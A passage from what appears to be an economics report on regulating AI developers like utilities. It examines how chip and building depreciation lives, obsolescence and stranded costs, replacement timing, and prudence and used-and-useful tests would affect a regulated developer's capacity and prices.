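The distortion grows because a 10% cap is much tighter for the firm with chips, and a tighter cap gives a firm more reason to expand its rate base. In both columns, an unregulated monopolist would keep 20% of its revenue as profit beyond the cost of capital. But the firm must recover the cost of chips within a few years, so it needs 70 cents of revenue a year for each dollar invested in them, against 26 cents for long-lived compute. Twenty percent of 70 cents is 14 cents, which added to the 8% cost of capital gives a return of 22%. The 10% cap cuts that return by more than half.

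With this revenue formula, the excess in the capital–labor ratio comes to

(return without regulation − allowed return) ÷ (allowed return + δ)

The excess is 3.25/12.5 = 26% for long-lived compute and 12/30 = 40% for chips. Depreciation is in the denominator, so faster depreciation would reduce the distortion if nothing else changed. If a developer using chips had less power over its prices and could earn only 13.25% without regulation, its excess would be 3.25/30, or 11%. Short lives make the mix worse only if the developer can charge about the same markup over its costs as a monopolist with long-lived equipment.

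The result does not depend much on how one measures depreciation. An evenly aged fleet of five-year chips loses 33% of its rate base each year, because much of the fleet is already partly written off. An evenly aged set of 40-year buildings loses 4.9%. At these rates, the excesses are 43% and 30%.

### Why a fixed λ misleads

The general formula for the regulated firm seems to contradict this result:

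R_K = r + δ − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

A higher δ raises the true cost of compute but does not appear to change the last term, the imaginary discount. If λ stayed at 0.52, its value for long-lived compute, the discount would still be 2.2 cents. Because the true cost rises from 10.5 cents to 28, the discount would be a much smaller share of it, and the capital–labor ratio would be only 8% too high.

But λ, the value to the firm of keeping one more dollar above the cap, depends on how fast its capital depreciates. The last dollar of chips entitles the firm to collect 30 cents but brings in only 20, so it provides 10 cents of spare allowance, compared with 4.2 cents for long-lived compute. To take the extra dollar, the firm has to give up $10 of chips instead of $24 of long-lived compute. Doing so loses it 20 cents of margin, leaving λ at 0.80 and the discount at 8 cents.

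A company has one cap and therefore one λ, so a fixed λ is correct for comparing two of its assets. Suppose a developer owns both chips and buildings, and the exponent of 0.4 on compute splits into 0.3 for chips and 0.1 for buildings. The discount is then 4.7 cents on a dollar of either asset, so the developer acts as if chips cost 23.3 cents instead of 28, and buildings 5.8 cents instead of 10.5. Per researcher, it uses 20% too many chips and 80% too much building.

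These figures probably exaggerate how freely a developer can trade buildings for chips, since a rack of accelerators needs a certain amount of space and power. Still, a developer can choose bigger sites, more backup equipment or its own power plant. A regulated return would distort those choices more than it would distort the number of chips.

Short chip lives also change the most a developer would spend on compute to replace an employee who costs $1 million a year. The earlier limit of $1.26 million becomes $1.4 million for the firm that owns only chips, and $1.2 million of chips for the firm that also owns buildings.

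### What lives companies assume

These examples use a chip life of five years, close to what owners of AI chips assume in their accounts. Companies report a life for servers and network equipment, a category that includes accelerators, but no filing gives one for accelerators alone. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the figures from the latest annual reports.

| Company | Life of servers, years | Most recent change |
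|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6, with some at 5 | From 5 to 6 in January 2024; some back to 5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 | None stated in the latest report |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 | None stated in the latest report |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 | Most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs | 6 | From 5 to 6 in January 2023 |

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft estimated the useful life of their servers at three or four years until the early 2020s, according to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm. Meta raised its estimate from four years to five and then to 5.5, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

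On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumed for some of its equipment, and Meta lengthened the life it assumed for some of its own. Amazon made the change because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, although Amazon had expected a reduction of only $0.7 billion in operating income when it announced the change (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*). Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

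Buildings last much longer than chips, and companies have recently been extending their accounting lives too. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 lists useful lives of 5 to 15 years for buildings. On its earnings call that July, Microsoft said it was extending the lives of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, based on its experience with them. About two-thirds of its $41 billion of capital spending in the previous quarter had gone to short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs.

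If a regulated developer spent two-thirds of its money on chips that last five years and one-third on buildings that last 40, each dollar would earn it 9.2 cents in present value above its cost of capital. The buildings would provide almost two-thirds of those 9.2 cents.

Power equipment is closer in lifespan to buildings than to chips. Large transformers often work for 30 years or more, though backup batteries need replacing sooner. For comparison, a critic of AI spending quoted by Fortune (2026) notes that steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

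### The dispute over longer lives

In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the largest technology companies of inflating their profits by overstating the useful lives of their equipment. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

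In a reply, *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper 2026) argues that the estimates are not unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can give the same server different lives without either being wrong. Resale also narrows the difference in yearly depreciation. A company that buys a $40,000 server and expects to sell it for $16,000 after three years records $8,000 of depreciation a year. A company that keeps the same server for six years and expects no resale value records $6,667 a year, only a sixth less, even though the useful life is twice as long.

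Cooper also thinks companies have reason to be realistic, because overestimating how long equipment will last leads to a visible loss later. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024 on equipment it had decided to retire early. The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet takes this as evidence that six years was too long. Cooper says the charges do not prove the earlier estimate wrong. Amazon's explanation, the faster pace of technology, fits both views, since an estimate can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out to be too long.

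Cooper is more concerned that American rules, unlike international standards, do not require a company to depreciate each significant part of its equipment separately. Suppose a computing hall contains $70 million of chips that last 5 years and $30 million of cooling equipment that lasts 15. The company would record $16 million of depreciation in the first year if it treated them separately, but only $12.5 million if it gave the whole hall an average life of 8 years. A commission that allowed the average would keep the cost of worn-out chips in the rate base for another three years.

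Another reply is that old chips can be reused for less demanding work. theCUBE Research argued, in an analysis that SiliconANGLE (2025) also carried, that chips bought to train the largest models later run existing ones. But it expected Nvidia's faster product cycle to shorten chips' official lives from six years to about five. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a conference on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

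Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accepts that old chips still work but argues that this doesn't settle the matter. A chip can run for eight years and still do most of its valuable work in the first three, so equal yearly depreciation charges would be too low at the start. A chip can also be depreciated sensibly and still be a bad investment. A commission would have to judge separately whether the depreciation is right and whether the purchase was sound, because it could approve the right official life for chips that the developer should never have bought.

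### How long the chips really last

Some critics claim that AI chips physically wear out. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, says they last one to three years and blames constant use, heat and poor maintenance. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces this range to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself, run at full utilization.

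While Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, it had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and errors in GPU memory caused 72. Those 220 interruptions work out to about 9% of the GPUs a year, but they didn't all destroy a GPU, because most memory errors need only a restart and a small repair in software. Even if every one had, about three-quarters of the GPUs would have survived for three years.

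Records of actual replacements are better evidence. At Delta, an academic computing cluster in Illinois, operators replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. Zeoli calculates yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. At the higher rate, 96% of the cards would still be working after five years, but that rate is based on only two replacements and less than five months of data.

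Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of the older V100 GPUs for five and a half years at more than 80% utilization, and only 0.4% had a serious type of memory error. That figure excludes other kinds of failure, and today's accelerators use several times as much power as a V100. Even so, the record makes a physical life of one to three years very unlikely for chips in a well-run data center.

Cloud companies also keep old chips in service for a long time. Google retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. These ages overstate how long a typical card worked, because the companies kept buying the chips after launch. But even a card bought two years after launch would have lasted six or seven years.

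Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of a chip's life. The critic in Fortune considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. But the purchase price doesn't matter when an owner is deciding whether to switch off an installed chip. Zeoli estimates that a six-year-old A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1.02 to $1.58, so its owner should keep it running. The same chip could still have been a poor purchase if its early rents were too low.

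Lenders also seem to distinguish between the two. They accept that the chips may work for six years but do not want to depend on the last few. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders agreed to depreciation over six years with no resale value, and argues that the chips' worth depends on what they earn after the first customer's contract ends. According to Zeoli, loans secured on GPUs typically require repayment in three to five years, before that contract runs out.

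The evidence supports an official life of five or six years for chips that the owner can move to less demanding work. For a developer that always needs the newest chips and has no other use for old ones, the right life could be closer to three years.

### Who would gain from a longer or shorter official life

For an unregulated company, the official life of its equipment changes reported profit but not what customers pay. Meta's use of a 5.5-year life for its servers, for example, did not raise what its customers paid. For a utility, the life the commission chooses determines how much customers pay and when.

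| Official life, years | First-year charge on $100 of assets | Total paid by customers | Margin above the cost of capital, present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $43.30 | $120 | $3.50 |
| 5 | $30.00 | $130 | $5.00 |
| 6 | $26.70 | $135 | $5.70 |
| 15 | $16.70 | $180 | $10.70 |
| 25 | $14.00 | $230 | $14.30 |
| 40 | $12.50 | $305 | $17.50 |

A developer with a generous allowed return gains from depreciating its assets over a longer period, because its money stays in the rate base for longer. Extending the period for chips from five years to six would raise its margin by 14%, and extending it for buildings from 15 years to 25, as Microsoft did, would raise the margin by a third. An unregulated company that lengthens these periods to impress shareholders has to report lower profits later if the estimate was wrong, but a regulated developer would collect cash from customers in the meantime.

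The longer building life could also hurt a developer that leases. Accountants generally treat a lease as a purchase on credit if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. Microsoft therefore expects to count more of its future data center leases as ordinary rent, which it leaves out of its reported capital spending. If a commission followed the same rule, it would leave those sites out of the rate base too.

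A longer depreciation life helps today's customers at the expense of later ones. Suppose the developer buys $33.3 billion of chips every year and the commission lengthens the depreciation life of new purchases from five years to six. Customers save about $14 billion in total over the first five years, then pay $1.7 billion a year more for as long as the purchases continue. A customer who could earn more than 10% by investing the savings would still be better off. If Burry's complaint applied to utilities, today's customers would be paying too little, and correcting that would add as much as $176 billion to their bills over three years.

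A developer might still ask for a shorter depreciation life. A company with heavy losses needs cash early, and one that doubts it can collect the full cost later would rather collect it now. If the allowed return were below the cost of capital, a developer would lose money for each additional year its chips stayed in the rate base, so any developer would want the shortest life it could get.

A very short official life would also give the developer a reason to scrap working chips, because it earns nothing more on a chip once customers have repaid it. In the fleet with $33.3 billion of yearly purchases, chips have a five-year official life and the developer replaces them after five years. If it kept them for eight years instead, it could keep the same number in service by buying only $20.8 billion a year. Customers would save about $16 billion a year, less any additional running costs. But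 the rate base would shrink to $62.5 billion, and the developer's margin would fall from $2 billion to $1.25 billion.

An official life of eight years would remove most of that reason. The rate base would be about $94 billion and the margin almost $1.9 billion, while customers would still save $13 billion a year. But the commission would have to be fairly sure the chips would remain useful for eight years, because after five years customers would still owe 37.5% of the purchase price.

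## What happens when chips lose value faster than the accounts allow

In the examples so far, a chip loses value evenly over its official life. But its value also depends on what else a buyer could get for the money. If new chips do the same work for much less, old ones lose value through obsolescence, even though they run as well as ever.

American commissions mostly value assets at original (or historic) cost, which does not change when new chips get cheaper. A developer's book value can therefore exceed what its chips could earn in a competitive market, and the difference is a stranded cost. Stranded costs can leave a regulated developer with too little compute, whereas critics of utility regulation usually expect overbuilding.

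### A $100 chip when new chips get cheaper

Suppose a developer buys a chip for $100. The chip does the same amount of work every year for five years and then fails. The price of new chips with the same capacity falls 30% a year, to $70 after one year and $49 after two. To isolate the effect of obsolescence, assume the allowed return equals the 8% cost of capital, so the developer earns no margin on its rate base.

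Under straight-line depreciation, customers pay $20 a year plus 8% of the chip's book value at the start of the year. That comes to $28 in the first year and $21.60 in the fifth.

In a competitive rental market, the chip's rent would fall 30% a year, because nobody would pay more for an old chip than for a new one that does the same work. The five rents would also have to repay the $100 with an 8% return. If C is the first year's rent, paid at the end of the year, then

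100 = C/1.08 + 0.7C/1.08² + 0.49C/1.08³ + 0.343C/1.08⁴ + 0.2401C/1.08⁵ = 2.33C

and C is $42.91. The chip's economic value at any time is the present value of the rents it has yet to earn.

| Year | Regulated charge | Competitive rent | Book value at year end | Economic value at year end | Book value minus economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.00 | $42.91 | $80 | $65.09 | $14.91 |
| 2 | $26.40 | $30.04 | $60 | $40.26 | $19.74 |
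| 3 | $24.80 | $21.02 | $40 | $22.46 | $17.54 |
| 4 | $23.20 | $14.72 | $20 | $9.54 | $10.46 |
| 5 | $21.60 | $10.30 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both sets of payments are worth $100 on the day of purchase, so investors get their 8% either way, as long as customers keep paying. But regulated customers pay less than the competitive rent for the first two years and more for the last three. If they could switch to a competitor after two years, the developer would have to match that rent, and its investors would lose the $19.74.

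This loss is much larger than the reward for overbuilding. With a 10% allowed return, the developer would earn a margin worth about $3.20 in the first two years, while the $19.74 loss, discounted to the day of purchase, is about $17. A developer that expected to lose its monopoly after two years would be reluctant to buy any chips on these terms.

### A depreciation rule that follows replacement cost

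A regulator could avoid the mismatch by choosing a different depreciation schedule. Rogerson (2011), in *On the Relationship Between Historic Cost, Forward Looking Cost and Long Run*, derives one that he calls the relative replacement cost rule. It sets each year's charge, including the return, in proportion to the cost of replacing whatever part of the asset still works, and scales the charges so that their present value equals the purchase price. For an asset that costs $100, the charge in year i is

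100 × k × sᵢ × αⁱ, where k = 1 / Σ sᵢ(α/1.08)ⁱ

Here sᵢ is the share of the asset that still works in year i, and α is the price of a new asset as a fraction of its price a year earlier. For the chip, s is 1 for five years, α is 0.7 and k is 0.613. The charges then equal the competitive rents in the table. They include depreciation of $34.90 in the first year, then $24.80, $17.80, $12.90 and $9.50.

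Under this rule, customers pay the same for a chip's work regardless of its age. A chip now in its second year cost $142.86. Its charge is 30.04% of that price, or $42.91, which is also the charge for a new chip. Prices therefore equal long-run marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit of capacity for one year when the firm can adjust its purchases.

Rogerson also explains why this cost is so high at first. To have one more chip this year, a developer can buy it now and buy one fewer next year. With interest, buying now costs $108 in next year's money, while waiting would cost $70, so having the chip a year early costs $38. The extra chip also fails a year earlier, so the developer must bring forward that replacement and every later one. This adds $4.91, for a total of $42.91. If new chips did not get cheaper, the total would be only $25.05. Faster progress therefore raises the cost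 of buying now instead of waiting, even though it makes computing cheaper in the long run.

Telephone regulators in the United States and much of Western Europe handled falling equipment prices differently, by basing regulated prices on forward-looking cost, an estimate of what it would cost to replace the network with new equipment. Rogerson argues that historic cost works just as well if everyone can foresee how fast equipment prices will fall and the depreciation schedule is right. Historic cost also relies on actual invoices instead of a disputed estimate. He concedes that forward-looking cost might do better when technological progress is uncertain, since the regulator can wait to see how far prices have fallen. That concession matters for AI chips because their rental prices have recently risen when most observers expected them to fall.

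Rogerson's rule would also slightly weaken the incentive to overbuild. With a 10% allowed return, the developer's margin on the $100 chip would be worth $4.07 instead of $5.04, because the chip would leave the rate base sooner.

### When straight-line prices are too high or too low

*Dynamics of Rate-of-Return Regulation* (Nezlobin, Rajan and Reichelstein, 2012) examines what happens when a regulator uses the wrong depreciation schedule for a firm that keeps buying new assets. If the schedule writes assets off too slowly, prices settle above long-run marginal cost. If it writes them off too quickly, prices start above marginal cost and eventually settle below it.

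They find that straight-line depreciation is right for an asset with a life of T years if its usefulness falls each year by a fixed share of its starting level. That share is r/(1 + rT). With r at 8%, it is 5.7% for a five-year chip and 1.9% for a 40-year building. In their model, usefulness falls because the asset wears out, while the price of new assets stays the same. But by Rogerson's reasoning, cheaper replacements have a similar effect. Straight-line depreciation over five years would be about right if new chips got 6% cheaper each year, but much too slow if they got 30% cheaper.

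For buildings, straight-line depreciation is usually too fast. If construction costs stay level and a building is as useful in its fortieth year as in its first, customers pay $6.60 a year for each $100 of capacity in a steady stock of buildings, although new capacity costs $8.39 a year. A regulated developer could therefore charge too little for its buildings and too much for its chips.

The error also depends on growth, because a fast-growing firm has mostly new assets. Nezlobin and his co-authors show that the error disappears if the market grows at the same rate as the cost of capital. When new chips get cheaper, it disappears only if spending on chips grows at that rate, which means capacity must grow much faster. The table applies this to a fleet of the chips in the example, all depreciated straight-line over five years.

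| Yearly growth in capacity | Average regulated charge per unit of capacity | Compared with the $42.91 cost of new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54.80 | 28% above |
| 25% | $48.20 | 12% above |
| 54% | $42.90 | Equal |
| 100% | $38.00 | 11% below |

A developer whose capacity doubled every year would therefore seem to have no problem with obsolescence. Its regulated prices would even be too low, which would encourage customers to use more compute than they would if they paid its full cost.

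The problem would appear when growth stopped. Suppose the developer's capacity has doubled every year and then stays constant, with the developer replacing only the chips that fail. (Year 0 is the last year of growth.)

| Year | Cost of new capacity | Average regulated charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $42.90 | $38.00 | 11% below |
| 1 | $30.00 | $33.60 | 12% above |
| 2 | $21.00 | $28.50 | 36% above |
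| 3 | $14.70 | $22.60 | 53% above |
| 4 | $10.30 | $15.40 | 49% above |

By the third year, a competitor that owned only new chips could supply the same capacity for a third less than the regulated charge. Customers might not notice the gap, because the regulated charge falls every year. If customers left, the developer would have to spread its old costs over those who remained, which would raise its prices further above the competitor's.

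A commission could remove most of this error without adopting Rogerson's rule. If it wrote the chips off over four years instead of five, but the developer still used them for five, the average charge for a fleet of constant size would be $43.04, almost exactly the cost of new capacity. The result depends on prices falling at a steady 30%. The shorter schedule would also leave each chip with no book value in its fifth year, which would give a developer with a generous allowed return a reason to scrap it early.

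### Why old costs can lead to too little capacity

*Dynamics of Price Regulation* (Biglaiser and Riordan, 2000) most directly challenges the idea that regulated firms overbuild. For a regulated industry with steady technological progress, it compares the best possible path of capacity with the path under "naive" rate-of-return regulation, which ignores part of economic depreciation. Under naive regulation, the firm eventually has too little capacity, because its prices have to recover the cost of old equipment that it should already have written off, and these high prices reduce demand.

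In Nezlobin and colleagues' model, each generation of equipment costs less to buy and run than the one before. Old equipment therefore becomes obsolete while it still works, but the naive regulator leaves it in the rate base. This has the same effect as writing assets off too slowly, so prices can be too high even if the depreciation schedule correctly reflects physical wear.

This result is compatible with the Averch–Johnson model, in which a regulated monopolist uses too much capital relative to other inputs. Biglaiser and Riordan predict too little total capacity, compared with what customers would want at prices that reflect current costs.

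The earlier revenue formula, R = A·K^0.4·L^0.4, can combine the two effects if K stands for units of computing capacity. Suppose the allowed return is just above 8% and, as before, 60% of revenue covers the regulated charge for compute. If book values kept up with obsolescence, that charge would be $42.91 per unit, and the last unit would bring in two-thirds of that, or $28.60. In a fleet of constant size with straight-line depreciation, the charge would be $54.80, and the last unit would bring in $36.50. The true cost of new capacity is $42.91 per unit in both cases.

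| | Capacity (unregulated monopolist = 100) | Compute per researcher above the cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated monopolist | 100 | 0% |
| Selling at current cost with the cheapest mix | 305 | 0% |
| Regulated, book values keep up with obsolescence | 337 | 50% |
| Regulated, five-year straight-line depreciation | 162 | 17% |

In the last row, the developer uses 17% too much compute per researcher, so it overbuilds in the Averch–Johnson sense. But it has only about half the capacity that customers would want at current cost. It still has more than an unregulated monopolist. (Demand in this formula is very sensitive to price, so the loss of capacity would be smaller in most real markets.)

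Old costs can also raise the cap so high that it no longer binds. In this example, a monopolist can collect at most about 50% more for compute than new capacity costs, but in the third year after growth stops, the regulated charge is 53% above that cost. The developer could charge whatever it liked and still not recover its spending, so the regulated return would no longer give it any reason to expand.

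Biglaiser and Riordan say only that the shortage comes eventually. A new developer with no old chips would charge $28 in its first year for capacity that really costs $42.91, so customers would buy too much and the developer would build too much to serve them. A regulated AI company could therefore overbuild while it was growing, then underbuild for several years once growth slowed. An observer who studied only the growth period would conclude that regulation causes excess capacity.

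### The telephone companies' $26 billion shortfall

American telephone companies went through a slower version of this. The cost of switching equipment fell dramatically after 1965, and newer switches replaced older ones that still worked and customers had not finished paying for. According to *Telecommunications Modernization* (Lawton 1988), a report for state utility commissions, by the 1980s the industry had what people called the "twenty-six billion dollar reserve deficiency". A company's depreciation reserve is the total depreciation it has recorded so far. The deficiency was roughly how much more the companies would have recorded if they had assumed realistic equipment lives from the beginning.

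The equipment lives that telephone utilities assumed were probably too long, though not by a large margin. Lawton reviewed studies in which the utilities assumed somewhat longer lives than unregulated firms did for similar equipment. Both groups mainly used straight-line depreciation. But an unregulated firm that writes equipment off too slowly has to absorb the loss, while a telephone company could ask its commission to let it charge customers for the loss.

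Many state commissions agreed to do so. Their most common remedy was the remaining-life method, which spreads the unrecovered cost over the time the equipment is now expected to last. If a company has depreciated a $100 switch for 10 years of an assumed 20-year life and then learns that it will last only five more, the yearly charge rises from $5 to $10. The second most common remedy was to calculate the deficiency in past depreciation separately and have customers repay it over a fixed period. In this example, a 15-year life would have left the switch with a book value of $33 after 10 years instead of $50, so the deficiency is $17.

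Shareholders also paid for some of the shortfall. Lawton lists then-recent write-offs of $3.2 billion at AT&T, $448 million at MCI and $356 million at US Sprint, which the companies attributed partly to modernization. MCI and US Sprint were largely free to set their own prices, so obsolescence could cause heavy losses even when regulators weren't slowing depreciation. More write-offs followed as competition spread to local service. In 1993 US West, a regional company created by the breakup of the Bell System, took an after-tax charge of $3.1 billion when it stopped using the special accounting rules for regulated companies.

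The remaining-life method works only if customers stay to pay the higher charge. Crew and Kleindorfer (1992), in *Economic Depreciation and the Regulated Firm under Competition and Technological Change*, argued that telephone regulators had a limited "window of opportunity". If competitors are about to enter, the regulator should let the company recover more of its costs early. If the regulator waits too long, the company cannot recover all its capital under either rate-of-return regulation or price caps.

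In the $100 chip example, this window is very short. During the first year, the competitive rent is $14.91 above the regulated charge, so the commission could raise the charge by that amount without driving customers away. In the second year, it could raise the charge by only $3.64. With interest, the two increases total $19.74, which equals the stranded cost at the end of the second year. If the commission waited until the second year, it could recover only the $3.64. Ordinary reviews come about three years apart, so the whole window could pass between two of them.

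A developer would also have reason to exaggerate how quickly its chips were becoming obsolete, especially if it needed cash. Some telephone companies supported their requests with the Fisher–Pry model, which projects the early replacement of one technology by another forward at a constant rate. Lawton warned commissions not to accept these forecasts uncritically. The model did not explain what drove demand, and a forecast could become self-fulfilling if a commission approved faster replacement because of it.

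### Replacing chips too early or too late

An unregulated owner can ignore a working chip's book value and should keep the chip as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. A 1989 paper, *Depreciation Policies in Regulated Companies*, showed that a regulated firm may rationally consider accounting depreciation, and may buy new equipment too often when better maintenance would be cheaper.

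After three years, the $100 chip has a book value of $40, and a new chip with the same capacity costs $34.30. The new chip's competitive rent for the year would be $14.72, and it costs $5 to run, for a total of $19.72. The developer should therefore keep the old chip if it costs $15 a year to run, but replace it if it uses so much more power that it costs $25.

Whether a regulated developer replaces the chip depends partly on whether the commission lets it keep collecting the $40, with a return, after scrapping the chip. If so, the developer loses nothing by replacing the chip and, with a 10% allowed return, gains a margin worth $1.73 on the new one. It would scrap the old chip even if that chip cost only $15 to run, and customers would pay for both. Lawton describes a similar concern about telephone companies, which wanted modern networks partly to compete in unregulated markets. Commissions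 worried that customers with no other supplier would pay for the upgrade.

If the commission instead stopped all payments for a chip when it left service, the developer would keep the chip even if it cost $25 to run, because customers pay the running costs and scrapping the chip would cost investors $40. The rule for dividing the loss therefore affects both who pays for the chips and when the developer replaces them.

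American electric utilities provide good evidence that a regulated firm can keep old equipment for too long. Cheap natural gas made many coal plants uneconomic, but utilities in states with traditional regulation retired theirs more slowly than other owners. In *Energy Transitions in Regulated Markets*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant model how a regulated utility weighs lower costs against keeping its old plants in use. In the model, 30 years after a sudden shift in technology, a company that minimized its costs would have retired 71% more coal capacity than the regulated utility. Under a carbon tax, the regulated utility would cut its coal generation in the short run by only 48% as much as the cost-minimizing company.

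According to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Regulated Markets Are Slow to Handle Change* (2026), a utility can keep a plant in its rate base only while the plant is useful, so it may run the plant at a loss to show that it still is. Utilities in both regulated and deregulated states responded to the price of gas, but those in regulated states responded much less when burning coal cost more than buying electricity. The regulated utilities were therefore unlikely to be just slow to react to prices in general. The study also estimated that they built too much new gas capacity, so they had too many plants, both old and new.

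An AI developer could do the same by giving obsolete accelerators low-value work while asking for new ones. The effects would not last as long as with coal plants, which can run for half a century, but the old chips would take up electricity and space that newer ones could use better.

Price caps reduce the problem because they limit what the company charges instead of what it earns. A typical cap lets average prices rise by inflation minus a fixed percentage, regardless of the company's costs. Keeping an obsolete chip therefore does not raise the price the company may charge, so the company has good reason to replace the chip at the right time. Biglaiser and Riordan find that price caps lead to more efficient replacement than naive rate-of-return regulation, but that caps with a limited term still distort the timing.

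Some evidence from telephone networks is consistent with this. Guthrie (2005), in *Regulating Infrastructure*, cites studies in which local companies invested more in modernization, such as fiber-optic cable, under price caps and similar schemes than under rate-of-return regulation. This does not show that they invested the right amount. For an AI developer, a price cap would have to fall steeply every year, and a regulator that misjudged how fast it should fall could leave the developer with either huge profits or too little money to buy chips.

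### What has happened to chip prices

The 30% yearly fall in the example is an assumption, and the market for AI chips has recently moved the other way. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the rent for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, under one-year contracts. The rent rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A 30% yearly fall would have reduced it to about $1.47 over those five months. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

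Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop once Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, made computing much cheaper. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons why rents didn't drop. Demand for running AI models grew very quickly, especially for agents that carry out long tasks and for openly available models. Memory became scarce. Server makers then raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or canceled new clusters. The index comes from a survey of more than 100 market participants. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals, but it checks the survey against actual transactions.

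The increase continued into the autumn. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity. On 7 September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month earlier. The newer H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, for $6.75. These are cloud rates, so they are not directly comparable with the one-year contracts. Prices were volatile, with the H100's rent ranging from the mid-$2s to above $3 within 30 days.

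These rents roughly match the chips' performance, which fits the assumption that old and new chips rent for the same amount per unit of work. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit calculations per second as an H100, and in September it rented for 2.1 times as much, so a dollar of rent bought only about 10% more arithmetic on the newer chip. The B200's advantage is larger for work that needs a lot of memory or can use less precise numbers. However, the price of a unit of work was rising, so old chips gained value when, under the theory of obsolescence, they should have lost it.

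Performance per dollar of purchase price can also improve more slowly than chip speed. According to Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), the H100 trained models two to three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, and new A100s sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2023. An H100 cost around $30,000, which was also two to three times as much, so buyers mainly saved on space and power.

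Resale prices are less favorable for old chips. Standard Mobile Company, which covers the used-hardware trade, reports that A100s were selling for $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, or 19% to 45% of the 2023 price. In the worked example, a three-year-old chip has a book value of 40% of its original price and an economic value of 22%, so this evidence could support either figure.

The resale figures are also hard to reconcile with rents. At the rents and running costs that Zeoli gives for an A100, a card that worked continuously would earn at least $5,400 a year, more than it costs to buy. The resale figures may be wrong or may describe less capable versions of the card, or a loose card may be worth little to a buyer without a server, power or customers for it. Better price data may become available, since SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*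 (2026) reports that a new market for used chips opened in July.

Other evidence suggests that old chips will stay useful for some time. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for openly available models helps older chips hold their value. A regulated developer that used its chips only for its own largest models would not benefit from this demand unless the commission let it rent out its old chips.

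Rents could still fall sharply if supply caught up with demand. SemiAnalysis expects them to depend on how quickly large clusters of newer chips come into service and whether demand keeps pace. A regulator's main difficulty is that the right depreciation schedule depends on a forecast that most of the industry got wrong in 2025. If a commission had adopted Rogerson's rule and assumed that chip prices would fall 30% a year, customers would have paid $42.91 in the first year for a $100 chip. With steady chip prices, they should have paid $25.05.

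Straight-line depreciation would have erred in the other direction. Suppose a developer bought an H100 for $30,000 and the chip is in its fourth year. With an 8% return, the regulated charge is $6,960 a year, or about 80 cents an hour. Even if server, power and staff costs tripled that amount, the total would be $2.40, well below the September rent of $3.28. At that price, customers would want more compute than the developer had, and the developer could use the waiting list to justify buying more chips at shortage prices.

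Those purchases could leave a larger stranded cost later. If a shortage raised the price of the $100 chip to $120, and the price of a new one fell to $70 a year later, the older chip's book value would be $96 but its economic value would still be $65. The $31 gap would be about twice as large as in the original example.

A shortage is also a good time to write chips down faster. While market rents are well above the regulated charge, a commission can raise the charge without losing customers and use the extra money to reduce the chips' book value before rents fall. Customers would probably object to paying more during a shortage, but if the commission waited until cheaper chips arrived, many customers could leave.

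## Used-and-useful and prudence tests applied to computing clusters

A depreciation schedule determines how quickly customers pay for a chip. American regulators can also bar a company from charging customers for the chip at all, on either of two grounds. In a prudence review, the commission asks whether the decision to spend the money was reasonable, given what the company knew at the time. Under a used-and-useful test, it asks whether the asset is in service and whether customers need it.

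An investment can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion cluster to fill signed orders, and the customers then switch to a cheaper product. The decision was prudent, but the cluster isn't useful. Now suppose the developer pays twice the market price for its chips without asking for competing bids, and customers keep every chip busy. The cluster is useful, but the commission could refuse to let the developer charge customers for the excess.

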